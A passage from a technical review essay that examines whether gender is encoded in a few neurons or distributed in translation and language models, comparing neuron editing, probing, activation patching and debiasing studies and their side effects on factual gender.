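Qwen's selected units were much more concentrated in the early layers than Llama's. The first six layers contained 78% of Qwen's selected units on one dataset and 91% on the other, compared with 47% and 41% of Llama's.

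To test the units, You and colleagues asked each model to rewrite sentences in a feminine, masculine or neutral form. They then repeated the request with "keep-only" masking, which turned off the units for the other two genders. They used word lists to count gendered terms. The table shows terms of the requested gender as a percentage of all words, before and after masking.

| Model and dataset | Feminine | Masculine | Neutral |
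|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, InclusiveGender | 7.98 → 8.15 | 5.91 → 5.93 | 14.19 → 14.42 |
| Qwen 2.5, GCGender | 4.06 → 4.12 | 2.51 → 2.69 | 6.43 → 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1, InclusiveGender | 7.55 → 8.44 | 13.22 → 13.55 | 22.44 → 22.13 |
| Llama 3.1, GCGender | 6.91 → 7.01 | 5.86 → 6.62 | 10.12 → 10.13 |

Each of these shares changed by less than one percentage point. The two other ways of selecting units caused larger changes, but often in the wrong direction. In three of the four settings for neutral rewriting, no method met the researchers' own standard, which was that terms of the requested gender should hold steady or increase and the others should decrease.

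Some of the changes are too small to interpret. When the researchers varied the thresholds for Qwen on GCGender, the change in feminine terms ranged from −0.22 to +0.08 points, compared with +0.07 for the thresholds they chose. They did not report the effect of masking the same number of random units. The study also reports two changes in the wrong direction. In masculine rewriting by Llama on InclusiveGender, masking raised feminine terms from 0.89% to 1.54% of words, but the study lists a fall of 0.65 points. It makes a similar error for Qwen on GCGender, where masking also made words of the wrong gender more common.

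Human ratings were more favourable. Two annotators, who did not know which outputs came from the masked model, judged 200 examples from each condition. They rated 85% and 87% of the outputs as expressing only the requested gender without masking, and 99% and 94% with it. One annotator thought masking made the sentences less faithful to the original meaning (86%, down from 93%), while the other saw a slight improvement.

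The ratings and the word counts may be consistent, at least for Llama. Its rewritten sentences were about 15 words long, so if masking corrected one word in every tenth sentence, ratings would improve by 10 points but the share of correct gendered words would rise by only about 0.7 points. That is within the range of Llama's gains for feminine and masculine rewriting. Qwen's sentences were longer, and most of its gains were too small to fit this explanation.

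The prompt already specified the gender, and the models usually produced it without any edit. Turning off the competing units seems to have removed some of the remaining mistakes. To show that these units can control gender, researchers would have to use them to override the gender in the prompt, or to set the gender when the prompt doesn't mention one.

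## Could gender have resisted control in translation for other reasons?

Bau and colleagues changed a word's gender in only 21% of attempts, and conjectured that this was because gender is more distributed than tense. But the nouns available in Spanish, the decoder's biases or a poor choice of neurons could also have kept the rate low. Later studies of translation models directly support some of these explanations, while others are only inferences from the design of the experiment.

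### What the encoder needs to store

Editing gender neurons in the encoder could fail because the decoder hardly uses them. The encoder that Bau and colleagues edited processes only English, and English grammar doesn't require a gender for *table*. The decoder can learn on its own that *mesa* is feminine, so it may need only the word's meaning from the encoder. It has to get tense from the encoder, though, because the choice of the verb *apoyar* (to support) doesn't determine whether the committee supports something or supported it.

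One reason to doubt this inference is that Spanish puts the article before the noun, so the decoder has to choose between *la* and *el* before it has produced *mesa*. Gender information from the encoder would help with that choice, and neuron 269 shows that the encoder had some.

The tense results give weak support to the general idea that an encoder stores what its decoder needs. Bau and colleagues took a tense neuron from an English-Arabic model and found its closest match in each of the other models. The absolute correlations averaged 0.58 for the three French models, 0.38 for the Spanish models, 0.33 for the Chinese models and 0.18 for the models that merely reproduced their English input. Bau and colleagues suggested that the correlations were lower for Chinese because it doesn't mark tense explicitly. But the Spanish figure is almost as low, and Spanish does mark tense.

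*Interpreting Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation* gives more direct evidence that the target language affects how much gender information an English encoder stores. Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues trained separate transformers to translate from English into German, Spanish and French, with about two million sentences for each pair. They tested the models on WinoMT, a set of English sentences that each mention two people, usually with a pronoun that reveals the gender of one of them. In one, a developer argues with a designer over a design that "she" dislikes, and "she" is the developer. They then trained a classifier to predict the gender of the person the pronoun refers to, using the encoder's vector for that person's profession or for the word *the* before it.

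The classifier did better with the German model than with the Spanish and French ones, by about 30%. The German model also gave the person the right gender in 64% of its translations, compared with 46% for Spanish and 42% for French. Always choosing the same gender would score about 47%. So an encoder trained to translate into Spanish may hold little usable information about a person's gender. Spanish and French mark gender too, so gender marking alone can't explain the German model's better results. These results concern people, so they may not apply to nouns like *table*.

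### Nouns without a counterpart

An edit to a noun of fixed gender can succeed only if the decoder finds a suitable noun of the other gender, which limits the success rate however well the edit works. If a share s of the edited words have a usable alternative, and the edit succeeds for a share q of those words, the overall success rate is s × q. If gender edits worked as well as past-to-present tense edits (q = 67%), a 21% success rate would mean that about 31% of the words had an alternative. If they worked only as well as present-to-past edits (q = 49%), it would mean that about 43% did.

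Both figures seem plausible, but nobody has measured s. Both published examples fit this explanation, because the decoder switched to a different noun. Articles and adjectives like *roja* have masculine forms, but the decoder can't use them correctly unless it also changes the noun.

A lack of counterparts could explain why gender was harder to change than number, but not why number was harder to change than tense. Only 37% of edits to number succeeded, even though few should have failed for lack of a suitable form.

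Nouns for people often have both masculine and feminine forms. In *Automatically Identifying Gender Issues in Machine Translation using Perturbations*, Gonen and Webster (2020) give the examples of *counselor*, translated into French as the masculine *conseiller*, and *nurse*, translated as the feminine *infirmière*, although the English gave no clue to the gender in either case. To change the gender, a system must choose the other form of the noun and, as *FairTranslate* (2025) points out, make the determiners, adjectives, verb forms and pronouns agree with it.

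### Gender spread over words

A model can also spread gender over the words of a sentence, so editing every neuron for one word would still leave the information in others. Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues studied this in a transformer that translates French into English (*Screening Gender Transfer in Neural Machine Translation*, 2021). They wrote 3,394 sentences like *L'actrice a terminé son travail* ("The actress has finished her work"), half with masculine and half with feminine subjects. *Son* agrees with *travail*, so it has the same form whether the worker is a man or a woman. The model needs information from the subject to choose between *his* and *her*.

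The researchers considered three routes for that information:

- The decoder could get it directly from the French noun when it produces the pronoun.
- The decoder could first store it in the vector for the English noun.
- The encoder could copy it into the vector for *son*, where the decoder would find it.

A model could use more than one of these routes, or other words in the sentence.

Probes trained to predict the subject's gender from the vector of a single word were usually right. In the last encoder layer, their accuracy was 90% for *son*, 91% for *a*, 89% for *terminé*, and 86% for both *travail* and the full stop. In the decoder, it was 88 to 92% for *the*, depending on the layer. Probes trained on random labels were right about half the time, so these scores don't come from memorising the examples.

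A later study, *Analyzing Gender Translation Errors to Identify Information Flows* (Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), varied how clearly the subject showed its gender. Replacing *le* or *la* with *chaque* (each), which has only one form, lowered the probe's accuracy for *son* from about 90% to 70%. Adding an adjective that marks gender, such as *français* or *française*, raised it to nearly 100%. The encoder seems to combine evidence from several words and pass the result to the rest of the sentence.

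To test whether the model uses the copy in *son*, the 2021 study replaced all 512 coordinates of that word's vector in the encoder's final output. The replacement came from a sentence with a feminine subject, a sentence with a masculine subject, or an average over the whole test set. The table shows how often each pronoun then appeared.

| Vector used for *son* | *her* | *his* | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
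| Original | 13.4% | 57.1% | 29.5% |
| From a feminine sentence | 17.3% | 56.8% | 25.9% |
| From a masculine sentence | 13.8% | 57.0% | 29.2% |
| Average | 13.2% | 57.4% | 29.4% |

Inserting the feminine vector raised the share of *her* by only about four percentage points. The edit changed every neuron for that word, so changing too few neurons can't explain the small effect. Wisniewski and colleagues concluded that there are several pathways and that the choice of pronoun doesn't depend on *son* alone.

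*Son* may just have been the wrong word to edit. Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Biais de genre dans un système de traduction automatique neuronale*, therefore also removed gender from the noun. They replaced its vector in the encoder's output with the average of its masculine and feminine versions, and measured

r = 1 − P(*his* | feminine subject)/P(*his* | masculine subject).

If r is 0, the gender of the French subject has no effect on the probability of *his*. The median r was 0.56 before any edit, so *his* was less than half as likely after a feminine subject as after a masculine one. Averaging the vectors for *son* left the median at 0.56, and averaging those for the noun lowered it only to 0.55.

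They thought the imbalance between *his* and *her* came mainly from associations between English words that the decoder learned in training. This could explain a general preference for *his*, but not the value of r. In about 95% of the sentences, the English words before the pronoun are the same for both genders, so any difference in probability must come from the French. A better explanation is that the decoder can get gender from several French words, including the article, which this edit left unchanged. Nobody tested this by removing gender from all the words at once.

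Bau and colleagues may have met the same obstacle. Their encoder passed information from each word to the next, and they modified it only at the words whose gender they wanted to change. But this is an inference from a different kind of model that translated in the opposite direction, whereas Bau and colleagues translated from English. Their examples also show that modifying the encoder at *parties* alone could sometimes change the gender of the whole phrase.

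### When the decoder prefers one gender

An edit can have a substantial effect and still count as a failure if the decoder is strongly biased toward the original gender. Wisniewski and colleagues measured this bias by comparing their translation model with a language model trained on the English half of the same text. The language model continued "The writer has finished" and similar openings without a French sentence as input.

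For subjects with a feminine article and a feminine noun in French, the language model gave *his* an average probability of 0.158 and *her* 0.022, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The translation model, which had the French sentence as input, gave them 0.278 and 0.216, or about 1.3 to 1. The French shifted the odds far towards *her*, but *his* was still more likely on average.

The researchers suggested that this preference also makes the encoder learn less about gender. A model can often predict *his* without using the source sentence, so masculine examples do little to train the encoder to extract gender. In the encoder's layers, the training updates from masculine sentences were 65 to 77% as large as those from feminine sentences. Increasing the penalty for choosing the wrong possessive improved accuracy for feminine subjects by only two or three percentage points.

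Something similar happens in speech translation, where a speaker's voice gives clues to their gender. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) found that an encoder-decoder model sometimes used the wrong gender even when a probe could read the right one from the model's hidden states. The study suggests that linguistic biases can override the evidence in the voice.

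Nouns for things involve no *he* or *she*, but a decoder may have equally strong biases in how it translates them. *Las partes interesadas* is a standard phrase in official documents, so a decoder trained on UN text would probably assign it a higher probability than any masculine alternative. Bau and colleagues did not measure this.

### How well does the source text control gender?

Changing *he* to *she* in the English sentence gives a model explicit evidence of a person's gender and lets the model process the sentence normally. If the translation still doesn't change, editing five neurons may not work much better.

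*Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for English-Italian translation. It used pairs of WinoMT sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with *he*. This pair counts as correct only if the model writes *la bibliotecaria* for the first sentence and *il bibliotecario* for the second. Minimal Pair Accuracy is the share of pairs that are correct. The paper tested three encoder-decoder models, and *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) added three decoder-only models. The last two columns below give accuracy on a larger set of single sentences.

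| Model | Type | Minimal Pair Accuracy | Masculine right | Feminine right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | Encoder-decoder | 6.1% | 70.1% | 20.6% |
| NLLB-200 | Encoder-decoder | 30.2% | 79.6% | 41.8% |
| mBART | Encoder-decoder | 38.5% | 83.2% | 46.5% |
| Llama 2 | Decoder-only | 13.1% | 80.8% | 23.3% |
| TowerBase | Decoder-only | 12.3% | 78.4% | 22.6% |
| TowerInstruct | Decoder-only | 36.7% | 72.9% | 52.0% |

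The pronoun thus controlled the noun's gender in 6 to 39% of pairs. The 21% that Bau and colleagues achieved falls within this range, so it isn't obviously low for a translation model. The comparison is rough, because the 6 to 39% comes from transformers translating nouns for people into Italian. Many of these nouns have both a masculine and a feminine form, so the lack of a gendered form can't explain most of the failures. None of the three encoder-decoder models used *la meccanica* for a female mechanic, although the word exists.

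Training can make a large difference. The three decoder-only models have the same architecture and 7 billion parameters each. TowerInstruct is TowerBase with further training on translation instructions, and it got three times as many pairs right as TowerBase, though its accuracy for men fell from 78% to 73%. The extra training didn't change the number of neurons, but it may have changed how the model uses them.

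The 2025 study also measured how strongly the encoder attended to the pronoun when it updated the vector for the profession. In OPUS-MT, one attention head in layer 2 attended to the pronoun noticeably more than the others. NLLB-200 and mBART had at least two such heads, in deeper layers. In OPUS-MT and mBART, attention to feminine pronouns was concentrated in particular heads, while attention to masculine pronouns was weaker and more spread out. In NLLB-200, different heads attended to feminine and masculine pronouns.

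This evidence is about attention heads, so it doesn't show how many neurons encode gender. Manna and colleagues note that attention weights don't establish what causes a translation. They also analysed only correct pairs, most of which involve professions associated with women, so masculine pronouns appeared mainly in sentences that went against a stereotype. If anything, the results count against the idea that distribution makes gender harder to control, since OPUS-MT had the most concentrated attention and responded least to the pronoun.

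Manna and colleagues present the conjecture as a result when they say the 2018 experiment showed that gender is "widely distributed across the network" and therefore very difficult to control.

### The effect of architecture

Models trained on the same text can also differ in how well they translate gender. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues, 2020) compared a system that uses a single encoder and decoder for all its languages with one that has a separate encoder and decoder for each language. With five languages, including Russian, the two designs had nearly the same BLEU score for English-Spanish (29.8 and 30.0). But the shared design gave people the right gender in 45% of its translations, compared with 58% for the separate one.

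In the separate design, the encoder's vectors held more information about gender. The decoder also spread its attention over more of the sentence, which could help it find a pronoun far from the profession. The amount of information in the encoder can't fully explain the results, so the decoder's use of it must matter too. Adding Russian to the training data changed the classifier's accuracy by at most three percentage points, but for Spanish it lowered gender accuracy by seven points in the shared design and raised it by almost four in the separate one.

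### Choosing the wrong neurons

Bau and colleagues scored each neuron separately and edited those with the highest scores. This method can select neurons that duplicate each other or that respond only to particular words. If *parties*, *questions* and *measures* made up a large share of the feminine words, a neuron that responded to those three would predict gender well without representing gender as such. Editing it would change the word's meaning more than its gender. This is an inference, but it is consistent with Antverg and Belinkov's results for BERT, where the neurons that a Gaussian probe ranked highest were generally the worst ones to edit.

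Editing a complete set can have a much larger effect. *Beyond Components* (2025) identified directions associated with gender in a language model, set them all to their average values for the opposite gender and amplified them. For masculine prompts, the model's score for *he* minus its score for *she* fell from about +2.5 to −42. The edit was far stronger than necessary, since −2.5 would have been a full reversal. The experiment tested English pronouns and edited directions rather than neurons, so it doesn't show that a better choice of five neurons would have worked in the translation model.

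### Why more than five neurons didn't help

If gender were just spread thinly across the layer, editing 20 or 50 neurons should have worked better than editing five. Several of the other explanations predict a plateau instead. Once an edit is strong enough to change every noun that has a counterpart, editing more neurons won't change the rest. It also won't help if the decoder gets gender from words the edit didn't affect.

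The editing method could also have caused the plateau, because it erased whatever else the edited neurons encoded. Editing more neurons would change gender more strongly but leave the decoder with less information about which word to translate. At some point the lost information could cancel the gain in control, even if gender were distributed. So the plateau is evidence against simple dilution but doesn't rule out a distributed encoding.

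### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most informative experiment would replace the encoder's output in stages. A researcher could run two sentences such as "The teacher has finished his work" and "The teacher has finished her work" through the encoder and copy activations from one to the other, a method called activation patching. *Translation Heads* (2026) used it on large language models to find the attention heads responsible for the output language and for preserving the meaning of a sentence. For gender, it would be useful to measure how often the patching succeeds.

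| Success rate | Activations copied | What a shortfall would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | All neurons, all words | Below 100%, the decoder lacks a suitable word or prefers the old one |
| B | All neurons, *teacher* only | Below A, the decoder also uses gender from other words |
| C | A few neurons, *teacher* only | Below B, the edit misses neurons that matter |

Bau and colleagues measured only something like C. Suppose that A were 38%, close to mBART's Minimal Pair Accuracy, and C were 21%. The edit would then fall 79 percentage points short of complete success, and 62 of those points would have nothing to do with how the encoder stores gender. Distribution over neurons could explain at most the remaining 17.

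This design works only for nouns that refer to people, because no two English sentences differ only in the grammatical gender of *table*. For nouns like *table*, a researcher could add the average difference in activation between feminine and masculine nouns to all 500 neurons.

One could test whether the shortage of counterparts was the main obstacle by repeating the original experiment with only nouns that have both forms, such as *profesor* and *profesora*. The success rate should rise towards the rates for tense if it was, and stay near 21% if something else was. The nouns would have to be common. When Wisniewski and colleagues translated their profession sentences from English into French, their model produced the right noun only 29% of the time, partly because many of the professions were rare.

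Choosing neurons by their joint effect on the translation would test whether the original five were a poor choice. If another five controlled gender much better, that would be evidence against both the original ranking and the idea that gender is spread evenly across neurons.

If the encoder stores gender because the decoder needs it, neurons like 269 should be weaker or absent when the target language is Chinese, which has no grammatical gender. Comparing target languages would test this without a new model, since three of the 18 models that Bau and colleagues trained translate into Chinese.

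## What else changes when gender neurons are edited?

An edit that stops a model from assuming that nurses are women may also affect how it handles factual gender, grammar or arithmetic. Some researchers report few such side effects from editing gender neurons, while others have found that removing stereotypes also damages the model's handling of factual gender. They disagree mostly because they measured different side effects.

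### How GKnow separates two kinds of gender

Veloso and Schütze wrote the GKnow prompts to test whether a model can lose its stereotypes without losing factual gender. Each prompt contains one clue and calls for one prediction, either of which can be a pronoun, a word for gender such as *female*, a first name, a noun such as *sister*, or a stereotyped occupation or trait such as *nurse* or *nurturing*. Pairing each kind of clue with the four other kinds of prediction gives 20 types of prompt. The eight with a stereotype in the clue or the prediction count as stereotypical, and the other 12 as factual. Names count as factual clues, although the researchers acknowledge that inferring gender from a name can be wrong.

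They used 6,992 of the 91,490 prompts in the full set. They focused on prompts that call for a pronoun or a word for gender, because the expected answer to the others usually had a probability well below 1%.

### Shared circuits

A circuit is the part of a model that carries out a particular task, described here as a set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Veloso and Schütze looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 and in Olmo, a transformer with 7 billion parameters. They used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates how much the prediction would change if one connection carried information from a different sentence.

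1. Pair each prompt with a version that has a subject of the other gender.
2. Run the model on both and record the output of every component.
3. Score the connection from component u to component v as (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) × ⅕ Σ ∂L/∂zᵥ. Here zᵤ is the output of u for the original prompt, z′ᵤ is its output for the altered one, and L measures the prediction. The derivative is taken at five points between the two inputs.
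4. Keep the connections with the highest scores, adding 10,000 at a time, until they reproduce at least 80% of the model's performance without the others.

They then ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured how much of the model's performance it recovered, which they call cross-task faithfulness. In Llama, the circuit for inferring gender from a stereotype recovered all of the performance on inferring gender from a pronoun. Circuits for predicting a word for gender recovered 77% on average on prompts that called for such a word, and 73% on prompts that called for a pronoun. These figures are high, given that a circuit only had to recover 80% on its own task.

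Some of this overlap is unavoidable because the model has to recognise the subject and produce a pronoun after both *nurse* and *sister*. The circuits would therefore share components even if the model stored the two kinds of gender separately. They also contain tens of thousands of connections, which is too many to show whether the same neurons are responsible for both.

### Zeroing 50 neurons

To test individual neurons, Veloso and Schütze ranked feed-forward hidden units by integrated gradients. This method raises a unit from zero to its normal activation in 20 steps and adds up the effect on the probability of the expected answer. They then set the units that contributed most to stereotyped gender predictions to zero, as someone trying to remove bias would.

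Zeroing the top ten units in Llama had little effect. The probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 67.7% to 63.6%, and the probability of the factually correct answer fell from 91.5% to 90.1%. Zeroing 50 units, about one in 9,000, had a much larger effect. The table also shows the effect of setting the same 50 units to their average activation instead. The probabilities are shares among three answers (the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word such as *they*), and the odds are calculated from them.

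| Llama 3.1, 50 units | Unedited | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical prompts: expected gender | 67.7% | 47.0% | 61.5% |
| Opposite gender | 28.9% | 23.8% | 31.2% |
| Neutral word | 3.4% | 29.2% | 7.3% |
| Odds of expected to opposite gender | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Factual prompts: expected gender | 91.5% | 79.9% | 88.2% |
| Opposite gender | 7.2% | 12.4% | 9.7% |
| Neutral word | 1.3% | 7.8% | 2.1% |
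| Odds of expected to opposite gender | 12.8 | 6.5 | 9.1 |

Zeroing the gender neurons lowered the probability of the stereotyped answer by 21 percentage points, but the probability of the opposite gender fell too. Almost all of the lost probability went to neutral words. The odds of the stereotyped gender against the other one fell by only about 16%, while the corresponding odds on factual prompts halved. So the edit made the model less likely to give a gendered answer after *nurse*, but its gendered answers were nearly as stereotyped as before. These odds are ratios of averages, so they are only a rough guide to individual prompts.

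Zeroing 50 random units changed none of the probabilities by more than 0.02 points, so the damage to factual gender depended on which units were zeroed. Veloso and Schütze also zeroed 50 units that ranked highly only for stereotypical prompts. This made the stereotyped answer slightly more likely (68.0%) and never changed the model's first choice. The units that mattered for stereotypes therefore seem to be ones the model also uses for factual gender, although the effect may have been small because excluding the shared units left only weak ones.

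The damage was worse in Olmo. Setting 50 units to their average activation lowered the stereotyped answer from 63.7% to 49.8%, but it also lowered the factually correct one from 90.1% to 57.5%.

### How a bias benchmark can hide the damage

The edit to Llama made the stereotyped answer less likely, and the share of stereotypical prompts on which it was the model's first choice fell from 79% to 53%. But the share of factual prompts on which the model chose the right gender also fell, from 100% to about 90%. On a benchmark that contains only stereotypical prompts, the edit would look like a success because the factual errors would not show up.

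StereoSet, a widely used bias test, has this limitation. Each of its sentences has a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless completion. Zeroing the 50 units in Llama lowered the probability of the stereotyped completion from 65.3% to 62.6% on the 104 sentences Veloso and Schütze used, a change that was not statistically significant. From this result alone, one might conclude that the edit helped slightly or did nothing.

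Testing general abilities helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, edited feed-forward layers of LLaMA 7B, an earlier model, to remove gender stereotypes. They measured the effects with the regression

y = aₛxₛ + a_f x_f + b,

where y is the probability of *he* minus that of *she* after a noun, xₛ is a human rating of how strongly the noun is associated with men or women by stereotype, and x_f rates how far its meaning specifies a gender. Both ratings run from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The edit brought aₛ from 0.235 to about zero, but it also lowered a_f from 0.320 to 0.038, a loss of 88%. Meanwhile, the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, hardly changed (30.3% before, 30.8% after). Few questions about science or law depend on whether *king* goes with *he*.

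### Selecting neurons more carefully

Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, report an edit with very few side effects. They first looked for units that push Llama-7B towards *woman* after "The nurse is a" and towards *man* after "The guard is a". One feed-forward unit in layer 20 had an activation of 1.09 for the nurse and −0.03 for the guard. When its activation is positive, the unit raises the scores of *herself*, *mother*, *woman* and *sister*, and lowers those of *himself*, *son* and *father*.

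Their search also found what they call general neurons, in the second and third layers. Zeroing two of these lowered accuracy on a reading test from 63.5% to 31.5% and on arithmetic from 51.9% to 7.5%. The model then answered "3+5=" with 1, and the activation of a unit in a later layer that promotes *eight* fell from 3.79 to 0.48.

To avoid such neurons, Yu and Ananiadou shortlisted 150 units, including some in attention heads. They removed the units that act mainly at the marker that opens every text, because the general neurons are active there. They then zeroed each remaining unit separately, measured the effect on gender bias and arithmetic, and chose 50 to edit. The table compares editing these 50 units with editing 50 from their earlier ranking, which had no such checks.

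| Llama-7B | StereoSet score | WinoGender gap | Reading | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.5 | 0.95 | 63.5% | 51.9% |
| Selected units | 61.6 | 0.81 | 63.5% | 52.0% |
| Earlier ranking | 70.4 | 0.73 | 28.5% | 2.0% |

The WinoGender gap measures how differently the model scores matching sentences about men and women, so a smaller gap is better. The StereoSet score is L × min(S, 100 − S)/50, where L is the percentage of cases in which the model rates a meaningful completion above a meaningless one, and S is the percentage in which it rates the stereotype above its opposite. The model with the best score on both measures of bias could barely do reading or addition tasks.

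Editing the selected units preserved the model's other abilities but removed little bias. In Llama 2, the StereoSet score didn't change, although the WinoGender gap fell from 1.02 to 0.84. The arithmetic result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Yu and Ananiadou used arithmetic to exclude harmful units when choosing which ones to edit. More importantly, they did not test whether the edited models still used *she* for a sister. There is some reason to doubt that they did, because the layer 20 unit promotes *mother* and *sister* as well as *woman*.

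### Protecting factual gender

A more direct solution is to measure factual gender and exempt it from the edit. In *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) trained a probe on three early transformers to find which directions carry stereotypes and which carry the gender of pronouns. They found stereotypes in 18 to 80 directions, depending on the model. They then removed either all of these directions from the top layers or all except those that mattered more for factual gender.

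They tested the models on paragraphs with a missing pronoun, whose gender is usually clear from a person's name or another pronoun. Without the exemption, filtering the top layer of ELECTRA lowered its accuracy from 65% to 51%. Accuracy on feminine pronouns fell from 62% to 28%, while accuracy on masculine ones rose. With the exemption, overall accuracy rose from 65% to 70%. The exemption helped the smaller of two BERT models much less. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% without the exemption and to 66% with it.

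Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) extended this idea to larger models in *Dual Debiasing*. They used 219 professions to find directions that carry stereotypes, and 13 word pairs such as *king* and *queen* to find directions that carry factual gender. Their method changes the weights of feed-forward layers to erase the stereotype directions, except where factual gender strongly outweighs the stereotype. The next table gives the regression coefficients aₛ and a_f with and without this exception.

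| Model | Stereotype: before → unprotected / protected | Factual: before → unprotected / protected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 → 0.118 / 0.128 | 0.311 → 0.171 / 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 → 0.098 / 0.119 | 0.322 → 0.159 / 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 → 0.084 / 0.140 | 0.333 → 0.157 / 0.209 |

Protection preserved more factual gender in all three models, but it also left more of the stereotype. In Llama 3, the unprotected edit removed 68% of the stereotype coefficient and 53% of the factual one, while the protected edit removed 47% and 37%. Both edits removed about four fifths as much factual gender as stereotype, so by this measure protection mainly made the edit weaker. Only the 13-billion-parameter model shows a clearly better trade-off with protection.

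The results look better on WinoBias, which tests whether a model links a pronoun to the right profession when the answer goes against a stereotype. Before editing, Llama 3 was 36.8 points less accurate on these sentences than on sentences that fit the stereotype. After either edit, the gap was about 19 points. By this measure, protection kept more factual gender and reduced bias about as much.

Limisiewicz and colleagues also proved that erasing the stereotype leaves factual gender intact if the two lie along perpendicular directions and are independent once the activations are known. They considered this unlikely in a real model, and their measurements support this view. In the edited layers of Llama 2 13B, the method erased about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes, but also 54 to 69% of the covariance with factual gender, which it was meant to protect.

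In translation, a badly targeted edit can replace one bias with another. The method was tested on ALMA-R, a transformer trained for translation, using the WinoMT sentences. For Czech, the gap between the model's scores on stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences fell from 26.3 to 18.0 points, but the gap between its scores for men and for women rose from 2.1 to 14.6. Stronger protection reduced the gap between men and women to 7.2, but the stereotype gap rose again to 22.4.

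### Why the studies disagree

The choice of models can't explain most of the disagreement, because Yu and Ananiadou got similar results in Llama 3 8B, which is closely related to the Llama 3.1 8B in which Veloso and Schütze found damage. The severity of the damage does depend on the model, as the results for Olmo show.

The metrics matter more, because Yu and Ananiadou measured reading, arithmetic and common sense, while Veloso and Schütze measured factual gender. Both sets of findings could be true of the same edit. Limisiewicz and colleagues also found losses in factual gender, even with a method designed to prevent them. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* measured another side effect, words of the wrong gender appearing in rewritten sentences. Its prompts specify the gender to use, so its results don't show whether an edit separates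 facts from stereotypes.

The method also matters. Yu and Ananiadou screened their units and made a weak edit, which may have harmed factual gender less than zeroing the top 50 units from a single ranking. Running GKnow on their edited Llama 3 would test this.

### Three causes of side effects

| Cause | What is likely to suffer | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron also serves features unrelated to gender | Grammar, arithmetic or other tasks | Choosing other neurons |
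| Factual and stereotypical gender share a mechanism | Factual gender | Editing only at particular words |
| The edit pushes activations out of their normal range | Potentially anything | Using activations from ordinary text |

The clearest sign of the first cause is damage to grammar. Veloso and Schütze zeroed five units in Olmo and gave it stereotypical prompts that call for a pronoun, such as "The nurse is nice, isn't". Across the prompts, the number of personal pronouns among the model's ten most likely next words fell from 308 to 130, while the number of base-form verbs, which make no sense after such a prompt, rose from 232 to 344. Some units that their method picked out for pronouns hardly distinguish gender at all. One in Llama separates *his* and *himself* from *he*, and one in Olmo promotes *they*, *he* and *she* together. Such a unit can strongly affect the probability of *she*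 because it helps the model produce a pronoun.

The two general neurons in Llama-7B are weaker evidence for this cause than they may seem. They are active at the marker that opens every text. The model processes this marker before it reaches *nurse* or *guard*, so the neurons' activations there can't depend on either word. They may support the whole computation without encoding gender. Their activations are also unusually large, so setting them to zero is a drastic change, and the third cause may account for much of the damage.

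The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from Llama 3.1, where zeroing the top units damaged both kinds of gender, while zeroing random units or units specific to stereotypes did almost nothing. *Observable Propagation* (2023) similarly found that, given a traditionally gendered name, a model used the same features to predict both the pronoun and a likely occupation. These results make sense if a model learns a single representation of *female* that activates strongly for *sister* and less strongly for *nurse*.

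Comparing zeroing with averaging suggests that the third cause contributed too. In Llama, both edits lowered the odds of the stereotyped gender to about 2.0, but zeroing damaged factual gender more and moved far more probability to neutral words. Both edits changed the same units, so those extra effects came from how far the units' activations were moved. But averages aren't necessarily safe. Averaging did serious damage in Olmo, and Veloso and Schütze point out that a combination of average activations may never occur in ordinary text. Replacing the units' activations with ones recorded from similar sentences would be a better test.

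### Poor selectivity without distribution

Even if a model encoded gender in a single neuron, a targeted edit would fail if the model used that neuron for both stereotypes and facts. Suppose the neuron has an activation of 2 for *sister*, 1 for *nurse*, −1 for *mechanic* and −2 for *brother*, and the model writes *she* when the activation is positive and *he* when it is negative. Setting the neuron to zero removes both stereotypes, but also the information the model needs to choose the right pronoun for *sister*. Subtracting 1 from every activation makes *nurse* neutral, but moves *mechanic* further towards *he*. No fixed shift or scaling of this neuron removes both stereotypes and keeps the facts.

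Conversely, an edit along a stereotype direction could change every neuron in a layer without changing factual gender if the two directions were perpendicular, as in the earlier arithmetic with grammatical number. Poor selectivity alone is therefore not evidence that gender is distributed.

It also matters less for the use Bau and colleagues had in mind, correcting the gender of a particular word, such as *doctor*, in a translation. A shared mechanism could even make this easier. A neuron that makes the model write *she* after *sister* might do the same after *doctor*, and editing it only at *doctor* needn't affect any *sister* elsewhere in the text. The edit would still have to preserve the rest of the word's meaning, which GKnow doesn't test.

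## Can gender be controlled along a direction instead?

If gender is distributed over hundreds of neurons, editing five of them may do little, but a researcher can change all of them together along one direction, each in proportion to its contribution. By the earlier arithmetic, this achieves the same effect with a much shorter edit vector. It works well for English pronouns, where editing one direction can switch *he* to *she* about as strongly as replacing a word's whole vector. There is less evidence that it works for grammatical gender, and one test in French failed.

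### Editing along a direction

Let **g** be a direction of length 1 along which gender varies, so that a word with activations **h** has the position **g**·**h** along it. The two basic edits are

removal: **h** − (**g**·**h**)**g**

steering: **h** + α**g**

Removal sets every word's position along the direction to zero, while steering shifts every word towards one gender by the same amount, α. A third edit, the swap, gives a word the position of a different word in a matching sentence.

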